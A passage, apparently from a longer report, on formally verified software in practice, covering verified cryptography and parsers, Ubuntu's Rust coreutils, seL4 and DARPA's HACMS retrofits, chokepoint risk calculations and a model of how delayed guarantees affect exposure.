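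Fiat-Crypto, which began at MIT, works at a lower level. It takes a large prime number and generates code for arithmetic on remainders after division by that prime, with a proof in Rocq that the answers are right. Slides by Cryspen (2023), Bhargavan's company, list versions in C, Rust and Go. Google uses the generated code for two common cryptographic methods in BoringSSL, the library that Chrome and Android rely on.

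Amazon's s2n-bignum library does the same kind of arithmetic in assembly code. Its developers prove each routine correct as machine code, so users don't have to trust a compiler. Amazon includes these routines in AWS-LC, the cryptographic library it maintains for its cloud services and customers. According to astrangeattractor, Amazon's engineers have found that proofs give them the confidence to try aggressive optimisations. This makes sense, because an optimisation that changed an answer would fail the proof.

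EverParse, also from Project Everest, replaces parsers, the code that reads incoming messages and interprets each part. A programmer describes the message format in a small language called 3D, and EverParse generates C code that provably follows the description. Microsoft uses it in Hyper-V, its software for running several virtual machines on one computer. The researchers and Microsoft's engineers chose which parsers to replace by studying past vulnerabilities. They described more than a hundred kinds of message in about 5,000 lines of 3D, from which EverParse generated 30,000 lines of C. Since 2021 the generated code has checked the outer headers of every message that passes through the virtual networks of Azure, Microsoft's cloud.

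The engineers would accept a slowdown of at most 2 per cent, and the new parsers stayed within that limit. The parsers also needed a guarantee against hostile virtual machines, which can change a message while it is being read. For example, if a parser checked that a length of 40 was safe and then read the length again, an attacker could change it to 4,000 between the two reads, and the parser would use a length it had not checked. The researchers extended their proofs to show that the code never reads any part of such a message twice.

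### Why cryptography and parsing came first

Cryptographic routines and parsers are small and change rarely. Many have a published standard that can serve as a specification. They take in some bytes and return others, with little effect on the rest of the program, so they are fairly easy to replace.

Their bugs can also be hard to find by testing. Curve25519 uses arithmetic on remainders after division by 2²⁵⁵ − 19. Programs for 64-bit processors often split each number into five pieces of 51 bits and carry from one piece to the next, as in long addition. If the code loses a carry only when one particular piece is all binary ones, random inputs trigger the bug about once in 2⁵¹ (2.3 quadrillion) tests. At a million tests a second, finding it would take about 70 years on average. An attacker who knows about the bug may be able to construct an input that triggers it.

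Programmers are also used to getting this kind of code from someone else. Most have heard that they shouldn't write their own cryptography, and many already use tools that generate parsers. The Everest team thinks this helped adoption, and that producing C code also helped, because customers could read it and could maintain it themselves if the researchers moved on.

The researchers chose these areas partly because they expected them to be suitable, so the list of successes can't show how many other components would work. But their failures suggest that larger components are harder to replace. They also built miTLS, an implementation of the whole protocol that secures web connections. Its interface is so different from OpenSSL's that applications would have to be rewritten to use it, according to astrangeattractor. Microsoft used part of miTLS in a networking project from about 2018, but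 later went back to its own library. The team concluded that a large replacement needs too much integration work and may still not do everything the old system did.

CompCert may not meet the speed condition. Programs it compiles can run more slowly than those from ordinary compilers, because nobody has proved the correctness of many optimisations that those compilers use.

### Ubuntu's new core utilities

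Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux, recently replaced components whose behaviour is much messier. These core utilities are small programs that users and scripts run constantly, such as cp, mv and rm, which copy, move and delete files. In October 2025 Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, released Ubuntu 25.10 with the uutils project's Rust versions in place of most of the GNU project's C versions. The Rust versions are supposed to be drop-in replacements, according to FOSS Force's *Rust Coreutils 0.12.0 Released* (2026). Nobody has proved them correct, so the main guarantee is Rust's memory safety.

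The date program can report when a file last changed, but the Rust version gave the current date instead. Ubuntu announced that the bug had stopped some computers from automatically checking for updates. It also stopped the daily backups of the user who reported it, according to It's FOSS's *Bug in Coreutils Rust Implementation Briefly Downed Ubuntu 25.10's Automatic Upgrade System*. Every old backup appeared to be from the current day, so the backup script never made a new one, and no error message appeared.

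Canonical then hired Zellic, a security firm, to examine the new utilities before the next long-term release. Zellic found 113 problems in two rounds, according to Ubuntu's *An update on rust-coreutils*. *Security audit of rust-coreutils* (Coopersmith, 2026) reports that seven of the 73 problems from the first round were critical and another 11 were serious. In total, 44 of the 113 received official vulnerability numbers, according to *uutils coreutils CVEs* (Funk, 2026).

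Many of the most worrying problems involved a gap between checking a file and acting on it. *Ubuntu 26.10 completa la svolta Rust* (ilsoftware.it, 2026) gives the example of rm, which might check that the item at a path is safe to delete. If an attacker then replaces the item with a link to somewhere else, rm may delete the wrong thing. The parser that reads a message's length twice has the same kind of flaw. Rust can't prevent it because the compiler can't check whether a filename still leads to the same file a millisecond later. The usual fix is to open the file once and keep using the open file instead of looking up its name again.

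Because of these flaws, Canonical kept the GNU versions of cp, mv and rm in Ubuntu 26.04, the long-term support release of April 2026. Ubuntu 26.10, released on 15 October, uses the Rust versions of all the core utilities, according to Linuxiac's *Ubuntu 26.10 Released with GNOME 51, Linux Kernel 7.3, and Rust Coreutils* (2026).

The Rust utilities still don't match GNU's exactly. Phoronix's *Rust Coreutils 0.12 Released With Fixes Sought By Ubuntu* reported in September that they pass about 95 per cent of GNU's own tests. Test suites concentrate on unusual cases, so this doesn't mean one script in 20 will fail. But the programs run in so many scripts that even a rare difference will affect somebody. Version 0.12 fixed a crash in rm on very deeply nested folders and a fault that could lose data when several copies of the install program ran at once.

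Licensing and dependencies also complicated the swap. *Ubuntu 26.10 полностью переводит Coreutils на Rust и лицензию MIT после аудита* (2026) notes that uutils uses the MIT licence, which has fewer conditions than GNU's. Uutils developers therefore have to write original code, and FOSS Force reported that in September they rewrote some passages that contributors had carried over from GNU. A machine translation of the GNU programs would match their behaviour more closely, but would probably have to keep GNU's licence. The Rust versions also depend on many outside packages. A commenter on Ubuntu's post counted 523 entries in the dependency list and asked whether anyone had audited them.

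A proof would have caught the date fault if the specification had covered that option. Writing such a specification for every utility would be a big job, because scripts can depend on error messages and exit codes that no standard fully describes. The old programs have flaws too. Ubuntu's *USN-8697-1* describes a memory error in GNU's uniq that Ubuntu fixed in 2026. Safe Rust would normally have prevented that error.

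Canonical at least made the switch reversible. Users of 26.10 can still run the GNU versions, according to ilsoftware.it's *Ubuntu 26.10 è qui*, so an administrator whose old backup script breaks can go back to them while somebody fixes it. Canonical also used a short-lived release to find problems before most long-term users depended on the new programs. Both precautions would also suit verified components, since a proof can't show that every customer's scripts will work.

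### Bugs at the edge of the proof

A proved component still has to exchange data with the unproved software around it, and many of the remaining bugs occur there. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Pedro Fonseca and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs in three proved systems in which several computers cooperate over a network, none of them in the proved protocols. Most were in the code that connected the proved part to the network and the operating system, and the rest were in the specifications and proof tools. For example, a proof may assume that each message arrives only once, but a real network sometimes delivers a message twice.

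HACL* has had similar problems. Bhargavan (2026) writes in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that its developers found errors in its specifications twice in nine years. More often, users found bugs in the hand-written C that connects the library to different machines. There are 1,800 lines of this code, compared with 135,000 lines of generated code. A reviewer can therefore concentrate on a little over 1 per cent of the total, which is a large benefit even though the proof does not cover that part.

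Translation can also introduce errors. Everest's researchers write their code in a language designed for proof, then convert it to C with a compiler that has not been proved correct. In the original language, adding 1 to 255 as an 8-bit number wraps round to 0, and half of 0 is 0. C does the same sum with more bits, so it gets 256, and half of that is 128. Customers could therefore have received a program that returned 128 when the proved version returned 0. The team found this and five other bugs in the compiler and its supporting code by running tests.

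Libcrux, a Rust library from Cryspen, has drawn the sharpest recent criticism. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026) quotes marketing claims that the library "has been formally verified" and offered "the highest level of assurance". *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library. Kobeissi is from Symbolic Software and once wrote part of EverParse.

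Nine of the thirteen bugs were in unproved code. One arose because different processors store the bytes of a number in different orders, and it caused real decryption failures in Signal's newest encryption system. DeepMind's proof of Signal's protocol wouldn't rule out such a bug, because it assumes the low-level cryptography works. Another bug was a missing safety check that the standard requires.

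The other four were in specifications and proofs. One specification described a multiplication wrongly, and the developers had assumed, without proof, that some processor-specific code matched it. Such a mistake doesn't necessarily make the running program wrong, but the proof no longer shows that the program is right. This is a more serious criticism than bugs in wrappers, because users can't catch such mistakes by reviewing only the unproved code.

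Bhargavan replied in February 2026 that nobody had yet found a bug in libcrux's proved code. He acknowledged two recent bugs in unproved parts and took the blame for one. He also said that Cryspen documents which modules it has proved and was making that documentation more precise, and that libcrux was still a pre-release library. His reply came before the later versions of Kobeissi's paper, so it doesn't answer all thirteen findings. According to flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, he later told The Register that "we did not do great with these advisories", the notices that warn users about flaws.

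Kobeissi found the same types of failure in Amazon's proved cryptography, but the two projects managed them very differently. For example, they differed in how clearly they stated what they had proved and how they re-ran proofs when the code changed. A buyer can ask about both without understanding the mathematics.

Developers can also guard a verified component against errors in the unverified code that calls it. A proof about an encryption routine may assume that the calling program supplies a key of the right length. HACL*'s developers turn assumptions like this into checks that run with the program, so the routine returns an error instead of continuing with inputs the proof doesn't cover. These checks can't catch every mistake. In C, a caller can pass a length of 64 bytes for a buffer that holds only 32, and the routine can't detect the mismatch.

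A system with several proved components has several of these borders. Galois' *Formal Verification Has Become Essential* says that proofs have produced "islands of trust" because different tools describe languages and hardware in incompatible ways. An owner who replaces five components with proved ones from five projects gets five separate guarantees but still has to test how the components work together.

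### A power-grid controller with no documentation

Suppose an electricity company wants to replace part of a 25-year-old controller that opens and closes switches on the grid. The vendor has gone out of business, and nobody has a description of how the controller's parts communicate.

EverParse is a somewhat encouraging example, because its developers have already replaced parsers for undocumented message formats inside Windows. They studied the old code, wrote down the format it seemed to accept, and ran the old and new parsers on the same messages to look for differences. They call this specification archaeology. The team has since built AI agents that draft format descriptions and use generated tests to correct them.

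But Microsoft had the source code, engineers who worked on the product, and an easy way to install the result. Like the dam operator, the electricity company may have only the compiled program, and it can't stop the controller for long to run experiments. It could buy an identical controller second-hand and test that, but it couldn't test every sequence of inputs. If the controller has 20 on-off inputs and its response depends on the last three readings of each, there are 2⁶⁰ possible combinations of readings, and testing them all at a million a second would take over 36,000 years.

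The company could also record what the controller does in service and require the replacement to do the same. The recordings would cover ordinary days well, but they could miss rare faults, when the controller's response may matter most. If a certain kind of grid fault happens once in ten years on average, a year of recordings has only about a one in ten chance of including it.

AI agents could help by analysing the compiled program, which contains the response to every fault, including the rare ones. But if the analysis showed that the controller waits two seconds before opening a switch, the engineers would still have to work out whether this is a bug or a deliberate delay that other equipment on the grid relies on. They would have to do this even if they could prove that the new part waits exactly two seconds.

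Even with a good specification, the company would need the old build tools or a way to build without them, a replacement part that fits the controller's memory and timing limits, approval from its regulator, and someone to maintain the result. If it can't get these, replacing the whole controller may be easier than replacing one part.

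## When a guarantee on one part protects the whole system

How much it helps to replace one component of a system with one that has been proved correct depends on where that component sits. The pessimist's fourth premise is that the system stays nearly as exposed as before, because attackers can use a different component. This is true of many systems, but not all.

### The weakest link

The economist Jack Hirshleifer described the problem in *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983) with an imaginary island where each resident builds a sea wall along their own land. The sea comes in over the lowest wall and floods everybody, so building any higher wastes money. Hal Varian applied the idea to computers in *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004). When the most careless contributor determines a system's reliability, that reliability depends on whoever gains least from taking care, relative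 to its cost to them.

Suppose a system has ten exposed parts, attackers have a 5 per cent chance of breaching each one in a given year, and any breach would cause serious damage. The chance that all ten hold is 0.95¹⁰, or 59.9 per cent, so the risk of damage is 40.1 per cent. If the owner makes one part perfect, the other nine still leave a risk of 37.0 per cent.

The owner also has little reason to start, because the first perfect part lowers the risk by about 3 percentage points, while the tenth lowers it by 5. An owner who can afford only one proof gets the smallest reduction.

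### A boundary that every attack has to cross

Now suppose the ten parts handle messages, pictures and maintenance, while the machinery sits behind a small program that passes on only certain commands. An attacker who breaches one of the parts must also get past this program to damage the machinery. If 1 per cent of the attackers who reach it get through, the risk of damage to the machinery is 1 per cent of 40.1 per cent, or about 0.4 per cent. The program cuts the risk a hundredfold, even though the ten parts are no more secure than before.

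A chokepoint is a part of a system that every attack of a given kind must pass through. The software that limits what an AI agent can access may be one.

The calculation assumes complete mediation, meaning that every damaging path crosses the boundary. Suppose engineers left a maintenance cable that connects one of the ten parts directly to the machinery. An attacker has a 5 per cent chance of breaching that part, and can then reach the machinery without crossing the boundary. This raises the total risk to about 5.4 per cent.

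It also assumes that whatever got the attacker into an exposed part doesn't also help them cross the boundary. If one in ten successful intruders used a stolen password that also opens the boundary, the risk is 40.1 per cent × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01), or about 4.4 per cent.

| Arrangement | Risk of serious damage in a year |
|---|---|
| Ten exposed parts, no boundary | 40.1% |
| One of the ten made perfect | 37.0% |
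| Ten exposed parts behind a boundary | 0.4% |
| The same, with a way round for one part | 5.4% |
| The same, with a shared password for one intruder in ten | 4.4% |

The ten parts may not be independent of each other either. If they all contain the same flawed library and attackers breach all of them or none, the risk without a boundary is only 5 per cent. But making one part perfect doesn't reduce that risk, because the other nine still fail together.

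The 1 per cent is better understood as the chance that one of the proof's assumptions is wrong than as the chance that any single attack succeeds. If the assumptions hold, the proved boundary will stop the thousandth attempt at a forbidden action as reliably as the first. If one is wrong, an attacker who discovers this may get through every time, and the same mistake would affect every system that uses the boundary. The owner of 1,000 identical vehicles should therefore expect either no failures or possibly a great many.

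The boundary also protects only the parts behind it. Attackers still breach at least one exposed part in 40 per cent of years, and they can steal any customer records stored there.

### How seL4 separates programs

DARPA tested such a boundary on real vehicles in a programme called High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS). The boundary was seL4, the proved microkernel.

*Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (Klein et al., 2018) explains how the seL4 kernel keeps programs apart. A program can use a block of memory or a message channel only if it has a capability, a record the kernel keeps that identifies the item and lists what the program may do with it. The proofs show that no program can gain authority or change data beyond what the system's access policy allows. Under a stricter configuration, a program also can't learn anything about another program without permission.

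For example, camera software might have permission only to send messages to the program that manages the mission. An attacker who takes over the camera software can send false pictures but can't read the mission program's memory, alter its code or contact the motors.

A vehicle's software needs tens of thousands of these kernel records, so engineers would probably make mistakes setting them up by hand. Instead, they draw the components and connections they want, and a tool called CAmkES generates the records and a proof that they match the drawing.

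The protection has limits besides the unproved start-up code. Heiser (2019), in *Making the (Software) TCB Trustworthy*, pointed out that the proofs treated the memory hardware only abstractly and didn't rule out timing channels, which leak information through how long an operation takes. Such leaks matter more for protecting secret data than for keeping a helicopter flying. Researchers were still working on the proof about timing in 2026 (seL4 Foundation, *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts*).

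### The quadcopter and the helicopter

Fisher, Launchbury and Richards managed the experiments for DARPA and describe them in *The HACMS program* (2017). The researchers developed their methods on a small open-source quadcopter, and Boeing's engineers applied them to the Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that flies itself but has room for two pilots.

A red team of professional hackers attacked the vehicles before anyone had changed them. It had six weeks, the source code and all the documentation, and found serious flaws in every vehicle. The team could connect to the quadcopter in flight, make it ignore its operator, crash the operator's computer and fly the quadcopter itself. According to Klein and colleagues, the team could also have crashed the Little Bird or sent it anywhere.

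In the first of three 18-month phases, the researchers rewrote most of the quadcopter's software, about 80,000 of 100,000 lines according to DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* (2025). They moved it to a more powerful chip and rewrote much of the flight-control and radio code in Ivory, a language that produces memory-safe C. They proved that the new software was memory-safe and that it dropped every message that was malformed or lacked the right credentials. The rebuilt quadcopter kept only about 80 per cent of its ability to navigate between satellite waypoints, but after another six weeks with the source code, the red team had found no way in.

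Few owners can rewrite four-fifths of their code, so the second phase is more relevant to old systems. The researchers added a second computer to the quadcopter, as on the Little Bird, so that one computer flew the vehicle and the other handled the radio and the mission. They deliberately put an unproved Linux system on the mission computer, with a computer-vision program and drivers for the camera and WiFi. seL4 kept Linux in one partition and the proved, security-critical code in another. Boeing configured the Little Bird in a similar way.

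This time the red team also got root access to the Linux partition, which gave it full administrator control there. In the invented example, this is like assuming that the attacker has already breached one of the ten parts, so only the boundary protects the other nine. After six weeks the team had neither broken out of the partition nor disrupted the rest of the vehicle. The team also attacked from inside the quadcopter in flight and destroyed the vision program, but the quadcopter kept flying normally.

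In the third phase, the researchers added a proved geofence, a program that overrides other commands to keep the vehicle inside a set area. In February 2017 the Little Bird flew a mission in Arizona while malicious camera software and a virus from a maintenance worker's USB stick attacked its mission computer. The attack took over some subsystems but didn't affect the flight, and the safety pilot never touched the controls. (DARPA's 2025 account has two pilots on board.)

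One team's failure to break in over six weeks doesn't prove that a system is secure. But the same programme had found serious flaws in the original vehicles in the same amount of time, and most attackers don't start with root access. DARPA says that hackers at the DEF CON conference later failed to break into the quadcopter too. The tests excluded physical attacks and radio jamming, and assumed that the hardware worked correctly.

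### Adding a boundary to an existing system

DARPA originally planned a "clean-slate" approach, according to its page *High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems*. The retrofit became more useful than that plan suggests, because it let Boeing keep software that nobody had proved. Klein and colleagues describe it in four steps, using a simplified version of the Little Bird's mission computer:

1. Put the whole system in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs on top of seL4. The old software still runs on Linux as before.
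2. Split it into several virtual machines. In the example, one handles communication with the ground and another uses the camera to navigate. A separate component shares the network between them, and engineers allow only the messages that each part needs.
3. Rewrite the most important parts to run directly on seL4, without Linux. Boeing did this for communication, encryption and mission management, and left the camera and WiFi in a virtual machine.
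4. Work out what the whole system now guarantees, given the separation and the quality of each part.

The first step, putting the whole system in a single virtual machine, adds no security, because an attacker who breaks into that machine still controls everything in it. The benefit comes from splitting the system into pieces and choosing what may pass between them.

The parts of the finished design vary widely in quality. Klein and colleagues call the camera's virtual machine the weakest part and expect it to have flaws. The network component is ordinary C code, and an attacker who took it over could alter or invent messages. But the messages are encrypted and authenticated elsewhere, so the attacker still couldn't send the flight computer a valid command.

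This method avoids two of the problems with proving old code. Nobody has to write a complete specification for the camera software, because the guarantee concerns what the software can reach rather than what it does. And Boeing's own engineers, who weren't proof specialists, did most of the work. Fisher and colleagues advise against verifying existing code when a team can write new code with a proof. This method largely follows that advice while keeping the old code in service.

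Klein and colleagues explain that a guarantee on one part protects the whole system only if separating the parts is enough to enforce the desired property, perhaps with a few small trusted components. If safety depends on a large old program's decisions, putting the program in a virtual machine won't make those decisions correct. In a water company's control system, for example, separation could stop the reporting software from altering the pump program, but it couldn't stop a bug in the pump program from running a pump dry.

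Old hardware is another obstacle. seL4 relies on the processor to enforce limits on memory access, and many small controllers have chips that can't do this. An owner who has to replace the controller as well as the software loses much of the saving.

Klein and colleagues claim that engineers can build systems this way for less than the cost of traditional testing. That would be a strong argument for retrofits, but DARPA is still collecting evidence on the cost.

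### From the Little Bird to the Reaper

Other military programmes took years to follow. According to Fisher's *Formal Methods at Scale*, the success of HACMS led Congress to tell the Department of Defense to study its methods. The researchers also tried the tools on satellites, ground robots and self-driving trucks. But *Correct by Construction for LSCOA* (Mills, Kapadia and Price, 2025) describes a decade of successes as "disparate, small-scale and largely unharnessed by the services". All three authors worked with DARPA, so they had no reason to play down its influence.

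DARPA's next programme, CASE, developed tools for designing security into complex systems from the start, as Cofer, Amundson and colleagues (2022) describe in *Cyber Assured Systems Engineering at Scale*. Its successor, PROVERS, aims to make proof tools usable by defence engineers who aren't experts, according to Trustworthy Systems.

A PROVERS team led by Collins Aerospace reported a first result in September 2025. *Integration of seL4 in a Flight Vehicle Mission System* (Cofer, 2025) describes running the company's unmodified drone mission software in a virtual machine on seL4. In a simulation that included the real type of processor, the software completed a surveillance mission with several drones and behaved as it had in an earlier flight.

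This shows that modern mission software can run on seL4, but it mostly covers the first of the four retrofit steps. Cofer counts the isolation and the single exposed interface as security benefits, and they help protect anything outside the virtual machine. But an attacker inside it would still control all the mission software there. The firewall and the program that monitors behaviour had yet to be added. Two of the applications ran elsewhere because they didn't fit on the one processor core that seL4 was using.

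In 2024 the Army tested a light off-road vehicle, the Polaris MRZR, under Assured Micropatching, a DARPA programme for software whose source code no longer exists. Mills and colleagues report that even a red team that had hacked the vehicle couldn't make it do anything its operator hadn't approved. If the result holds up, it is encouraging for anyone who has only the compiled program, such as the owner of an old dam controller. Their article doesn't describe the test in enough detail to judge how hard the red team tried.

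In 2024 DARPA launched a larger effort to use these tools on equipment in service. The following June, more than eight years after the Little Bird's flight, Breaking Defense (2025) reported that each military service would choose a platform and that the Air Force would start with the MQ-9 Reaper drone. Mills and colleagues write that the Army is considering a whole line of purchases instead of one vehicle.

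DARPA's *Resilient Software Systems Capstone* says each project will take about 24 months and will measure the cost, time and expertise needed. A project that started in June 2025 would therefore finish around mid-2027. DARPA also plans smaller 18-month projects in which a red team attacks a system before and after the changes, as in HACMS. In May 2026, Shull (2026) was still proposing to use data from current pilots to identify useful measures of cost and benefit, so the economic case is still unsettled.

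More of the 2026 work resembles the stepwise retrofit. According to the seL4 Foundation, DornerWorks is building software that lets a satellite run all its old code in a virtual machine on seL4. Developers can then move one application out at a time, and the satellite works at every stage. ABB, which makes control equipment for power and transport, has evaluated seL4 as a way to run safety-critical functions and less important software on the same computer. It hopes to update the less important software without recertifying everything. Galois and DornerWorks also proved properties of an existing C network driver for a system already in use. These accounts come from summaries of conference talks by people who build the systems, so they are better evidence of interest than of results.

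### Harm through permitted channels

A boundary can meet its proven specification and still let an attacker do damage with commands it is supposed to pass on. Amorim, Taylor and colleagues (2025) make this criticism of HACMS in *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks*. The rebuilt quadcopter dropped malformed and unauthenticated messages, but it would obey a harmful command that was well formed and came from someone with the right credentials.

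One example is a drone with a parachute. The manual for ArduPilot, a popular autopilot, says that the parachute should open only when the drone isn't climbing, but the software doesn't enforce this, so a disgruntled employee at the control station could open it during a climb. Another autopilot, PX4, lets users set the maximum pitch rate (how fast the nose may tilt up or down) as high as 1,800 degrees a second. When certain other settings are high, a maximum of 221 is enough to crash the drone. HACMS's geofence would keep such a drone inside its area, but it wouldn't stop the crash.

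Amorim and colleagues add a monitor that checks whether each command is safe in the drone's current state. seL4 stops a hacked network driver from bypassing the monitor, which restores complete mediation. In simulation, the monitor detected all three kinds of attack they tried. With PX4, the average message delay rose from 1 to 6.9 milliseconds, nearly all of it because of how they separated the programs. An operator could still control the drone.

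To write the monitor's rules, someone has to know which commands are dangerous and when. Strict rules can also cause harm. A skilled pilot might try to open the parachute when the rules forbid it, to slow the drone and avoid a collision, and the monitor would block the command.

Stolen credentials raise the same difficulty, because a proof that the boundary accepts only commands signed with the right key doesn't protect the system once a thief has the key. A limit on what the real operator may do also limits the thief, which is why the geofence worked against malicious insiders in the HACMS tests.

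Misconfiguration can open a path that nobody intended. CAmkES can prove that the running system matches the engineers' drawing, but if an engineer draws an unnecessary connection from the camera to the flight computer, the tool will create it. The Computing Research Association's *The Surprising Security Benefits of End-to-End Formal Proofs* (2018) notes that proof leaves much less code to audit, but that people can still make serious mistakes in auditing it.

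Hardware can also provide a way around the separation. Some devices write to memory without going through the processor, so a hacked camera might overwrite the flight software unless other hardware restricts where it can write. Klein and colleagues recommend using such restricting hardware when a virtual machine controls a device directly. A faulty chip could also break the separation.

### Real break-ins that a boundary would have stopped

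Cars provide the clearest examples. In 2015 two researchers took remote control of a Jeep Cherokee while a journalist was driving it on a highway, and disabled its transmission. The demonstration led to a recall of 1.4 million vehicles. Fisher and colleagues explain that the researchers got in through the telematics unit, which connects the car to a phone network. A verified boundary between that unit and the transmission would have stopped them if it had passed on only the few messages the unit needed to send.

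Earlier experiments by Tadayoshi Kohno and Stefan Savage show why a boundary would have been better than securing one entry point. In 2011 they broke into a car in four ways without touching it: through a repair shop's computer, the Bluetooth connection, the phone link and a specially made song on a CD. Fixing the CD player would have left three routes open. All four were dangerous because any computer in the car could contact the others and replace their software. One boundary could have protected the brakes from three of the attacks, but the repair shop's computer is harder to block because mechanics sometimes need to install new brake software.

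A boundary between components would have prevented only part of the damage from Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that researchers found in 2014. It let attackers read secret keys and other data from a server's memory. A server that kept its keys in a separate component that no other program could read, as the HACMS quadcopter did, wouldn't have leaked them. But attackers could still have read any passwords or messages in the vulnerable program's own memory.

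DARPA presents its tools partly as an answer to Volt Typhoon, a Chinese-sponsored group that gained access to American telecommunications and utility networks. But according to DARPA, which cites the director of the FBI, the group used tools that defenders expected to see because they were already on those networks. A boundary can't distinguish an intruder from an administrator if both use the same tools to send the same permitted commands. It would protect a utility's pumps or switches only if the computers the intruders reached had no permission to control them.

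## What a guarantee is still worth when it comes late

Volt Typhoon had broken into utility networks before anyone offered those utilities a formally verified security boundary. A guarantee takes effect when an operator installs the verified component, and its value after that depends on the kind of harm.

Some harm recurs until somebody removes the flaw that causes it. If a bug shuts down a water company's pumps every winter, a guarantee that rules out the bug will stop the shutdowns whenever it arrives, though a five-year delay means five more winters of shutdowns. Other harm can't be undone. Before the guarantee arrives, attackers may have copied confidential data, hidden a way back into the system or wrecked machinery, and staff may have forgotten how to work without the software. A late guarantee can prevent more harm of this kind, but it doesn't repair what has already happened.

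### A hospital scanner

Microsoft patched a flaw in Windows in March 2017. WannaCry, a program that spread by itself and locked files for ransom, struck 59 days later and disrupted 81 of England's 236 hospital trusts, according to *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026).

Suppose malware keeps getting into a hospital's scanner through one flaw and shuts it down for two days a year. At 15 patients a day, 30 people a year lose their appointments. If the hospital keeps the scanner for 15 years, a guarantee that arrives after 3 years saves 360 appointments, and one that arrives after 8 years saves 210. The later guarantee is worth a little under 60 per cent as much as the earlier one, but that may still be far more than it costs.

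Even here, some of the harm is permanent. Most patients can book another appointment, but a two-month delay in finding a tumour can't be undone.

### A leaked archive

In 2026, attackers using ARTEX, a free AI hacking kit, stole the personal information of about 67,000 people from financial institutions in South Korea, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook*. If a bank installs a new database after such a theft, and the database is proven to release records only to people with permission, this can prevent another theft through the database, but it does nothing about the copies that criminals already have.

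The harm from stolen data can continue after the flaw that exposed it is fixed, depending on what was stolen. A bank can cancel a card number in minutes, but nobody can change their date of birth or medical history, so criminals can use those details for fraud for years.

The guarantee is worth more if the archive is still growing. If 6,000 new customers join the bank every year, then over the next ten years the new database will protect 60,000 people whose records the thieves never had. If the thieves took the entire archive of a company that closed years ago, the guarantee is worth almost nothing.

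### A grid controller with an intruder nearby

Suppose an electricity company installs a proved controller without knowing that an intruder has been in its network for a year. This is unusual but realistic. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that in the 2025 investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response unit, the median intruder went undetected for 14 days, but for 122 days in espionage cases. One hidden program, BRICKSTORM, stayed in place for nearly 400 days and routinely survived restarts and standard clean-ups. A company that keeps its logs for the usual 90 days would have no record of roughly the first 310.

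Replacing the old controller removes anything the intruder hid inside it. But if the intruder has also stolen an operator's password, or taken over the computer that engineers use to configure the controller, the intruder can control the new one as well. If the engineers copy the old settings across, they may also copy the intruder's changes. Many proofs show only that a system that starts in a safe state stays in one, so they don't apply if it starts in an unsafe state. The square-root program's invariant likewise had to be true before the loop started.

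The company therefore has to look for intruders before it relies on the guarantee. When Citrix network equipment was under attack in September 2026, Mandiant's chief technology officer, Charles Carmakal, told Citrix customers to check for a break-in before patching, because a patch alone might not remove the intruder, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026). The electricity company would also need to replace its passwords and keys and compare the settings with a record it trusts.

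If the search misses something, a proved limit on what operators may do will still restrict the intruder, as the geofence did in the HACMS tests. But the limit can't undo damage done before it was in place, such as a burned-out transformer.

Lost skills make all this harder. If a company's engineers have let an AI agent configure their controllers for ten years, perhaps nobody there can tell whether the settings are right. The company can retrain people, which makes this loss easier to reverse than a data theft, but it needs somebody who still knows enough to teach them.

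### A model with invented numbers

A simple model shows how delay affects a large number of systems. All its numbers are invented. Let U be the number of unverified systems in service. Organisations install a new systems a year, and a share m of these are verified. They also replace a fraction d of the unverified systems each year in the normal course of business, and retrofit guarantees to another fraction r. The number of unverified systems then changes at the rate

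dU/dt = a(1 − m) − (d + r)U

Suppose U starts at 100, a is 10 and d is 0.05. At first nobody can afford guarantees, so m and r are both zero. About ten unverified systems arrive in the first year and five leave. When guarantees become affordable, m jumps to 0.9 and, in the versions with retrofit, r rises to 0.15.

U moves towards the level at which arrivals equal departures, which is a(1 − m)/(d + r). Over t years, its distance from that level is multiplied by e^(−(d + r)t). Before guarantees arrive, the level is 10/0.05 = 200, so U grows from 100 to 114 by year 3 and to 133 by year 8. Once they arrive, the level without retrofit drops to 1/0.05 = 20. If guarantees arrive in year 3, U is 94 above the new level and has 17 years to fall, so in year 20 it is 20 + 94 × e^(−0.85), or about 60.

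The last column of the table measures exposure. One system that stays unverified for one year adds one system-year.

| Guarantees become affordable | Retrofit rate | Unverified systems in year 20 | Exposure over 20 years (system-years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 163 | 2,736 |
| Year 8 | 0 | 82 | 2,200 |
| Year 3 | 0 | 60 | 1,737 |
| Year 8 | 0.15 | 17 | 1,582 |
| Year 3 | 0.15 | 9 | 933 |

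With these numbers, the retrofit rate affects how many unverified systems remain much more than the date the guarantees arrive. Late guarantees with retrofit leave 17 unverified systems, compared with 60 for early guarantees without it. Given enough time, U ends up near 20 without retrofit and near 5 with it, regardless of when the guarantees arrived.

But the date greatly affects how much harm is done in the meantime. A five-year delay raises total exposure by 70 per cent with retrofit but by only 27 per cent without it, because without retrofit fewer systems would have received guarantees in those five years anyway.

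Recurring harm in year 20 depends on how many unverified systems remain in that year, while irreversible harm accumulates over all the years that systems are exposed. If attackers did permanent damage to 1 per cent of unverified systems each year, there would be about 27 cases over 20 years without guarantees, 16 if guarantees arrived late with retrofit, and 9 if they arrived early with retrofit. Late guarantees would therefore prevent nearly two-thirds as many cases as early ones.

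A retrofit rate of 0.15 is probably optimistic. Federal agencies worked through their 2019 modernisation list at a pace that implies a combined replacement and retrofit rate of about 0.10 a year, half the model's 0.20, even though these were the systems they most wanted to modernise. At 0.10, the number left in year 20 would be 29 with early guarantees and 47 with late ones. astrangeattractor warns that organisations that can't tolerate downtime may be extremely conservative about installing even critical security patches, let alone new code.

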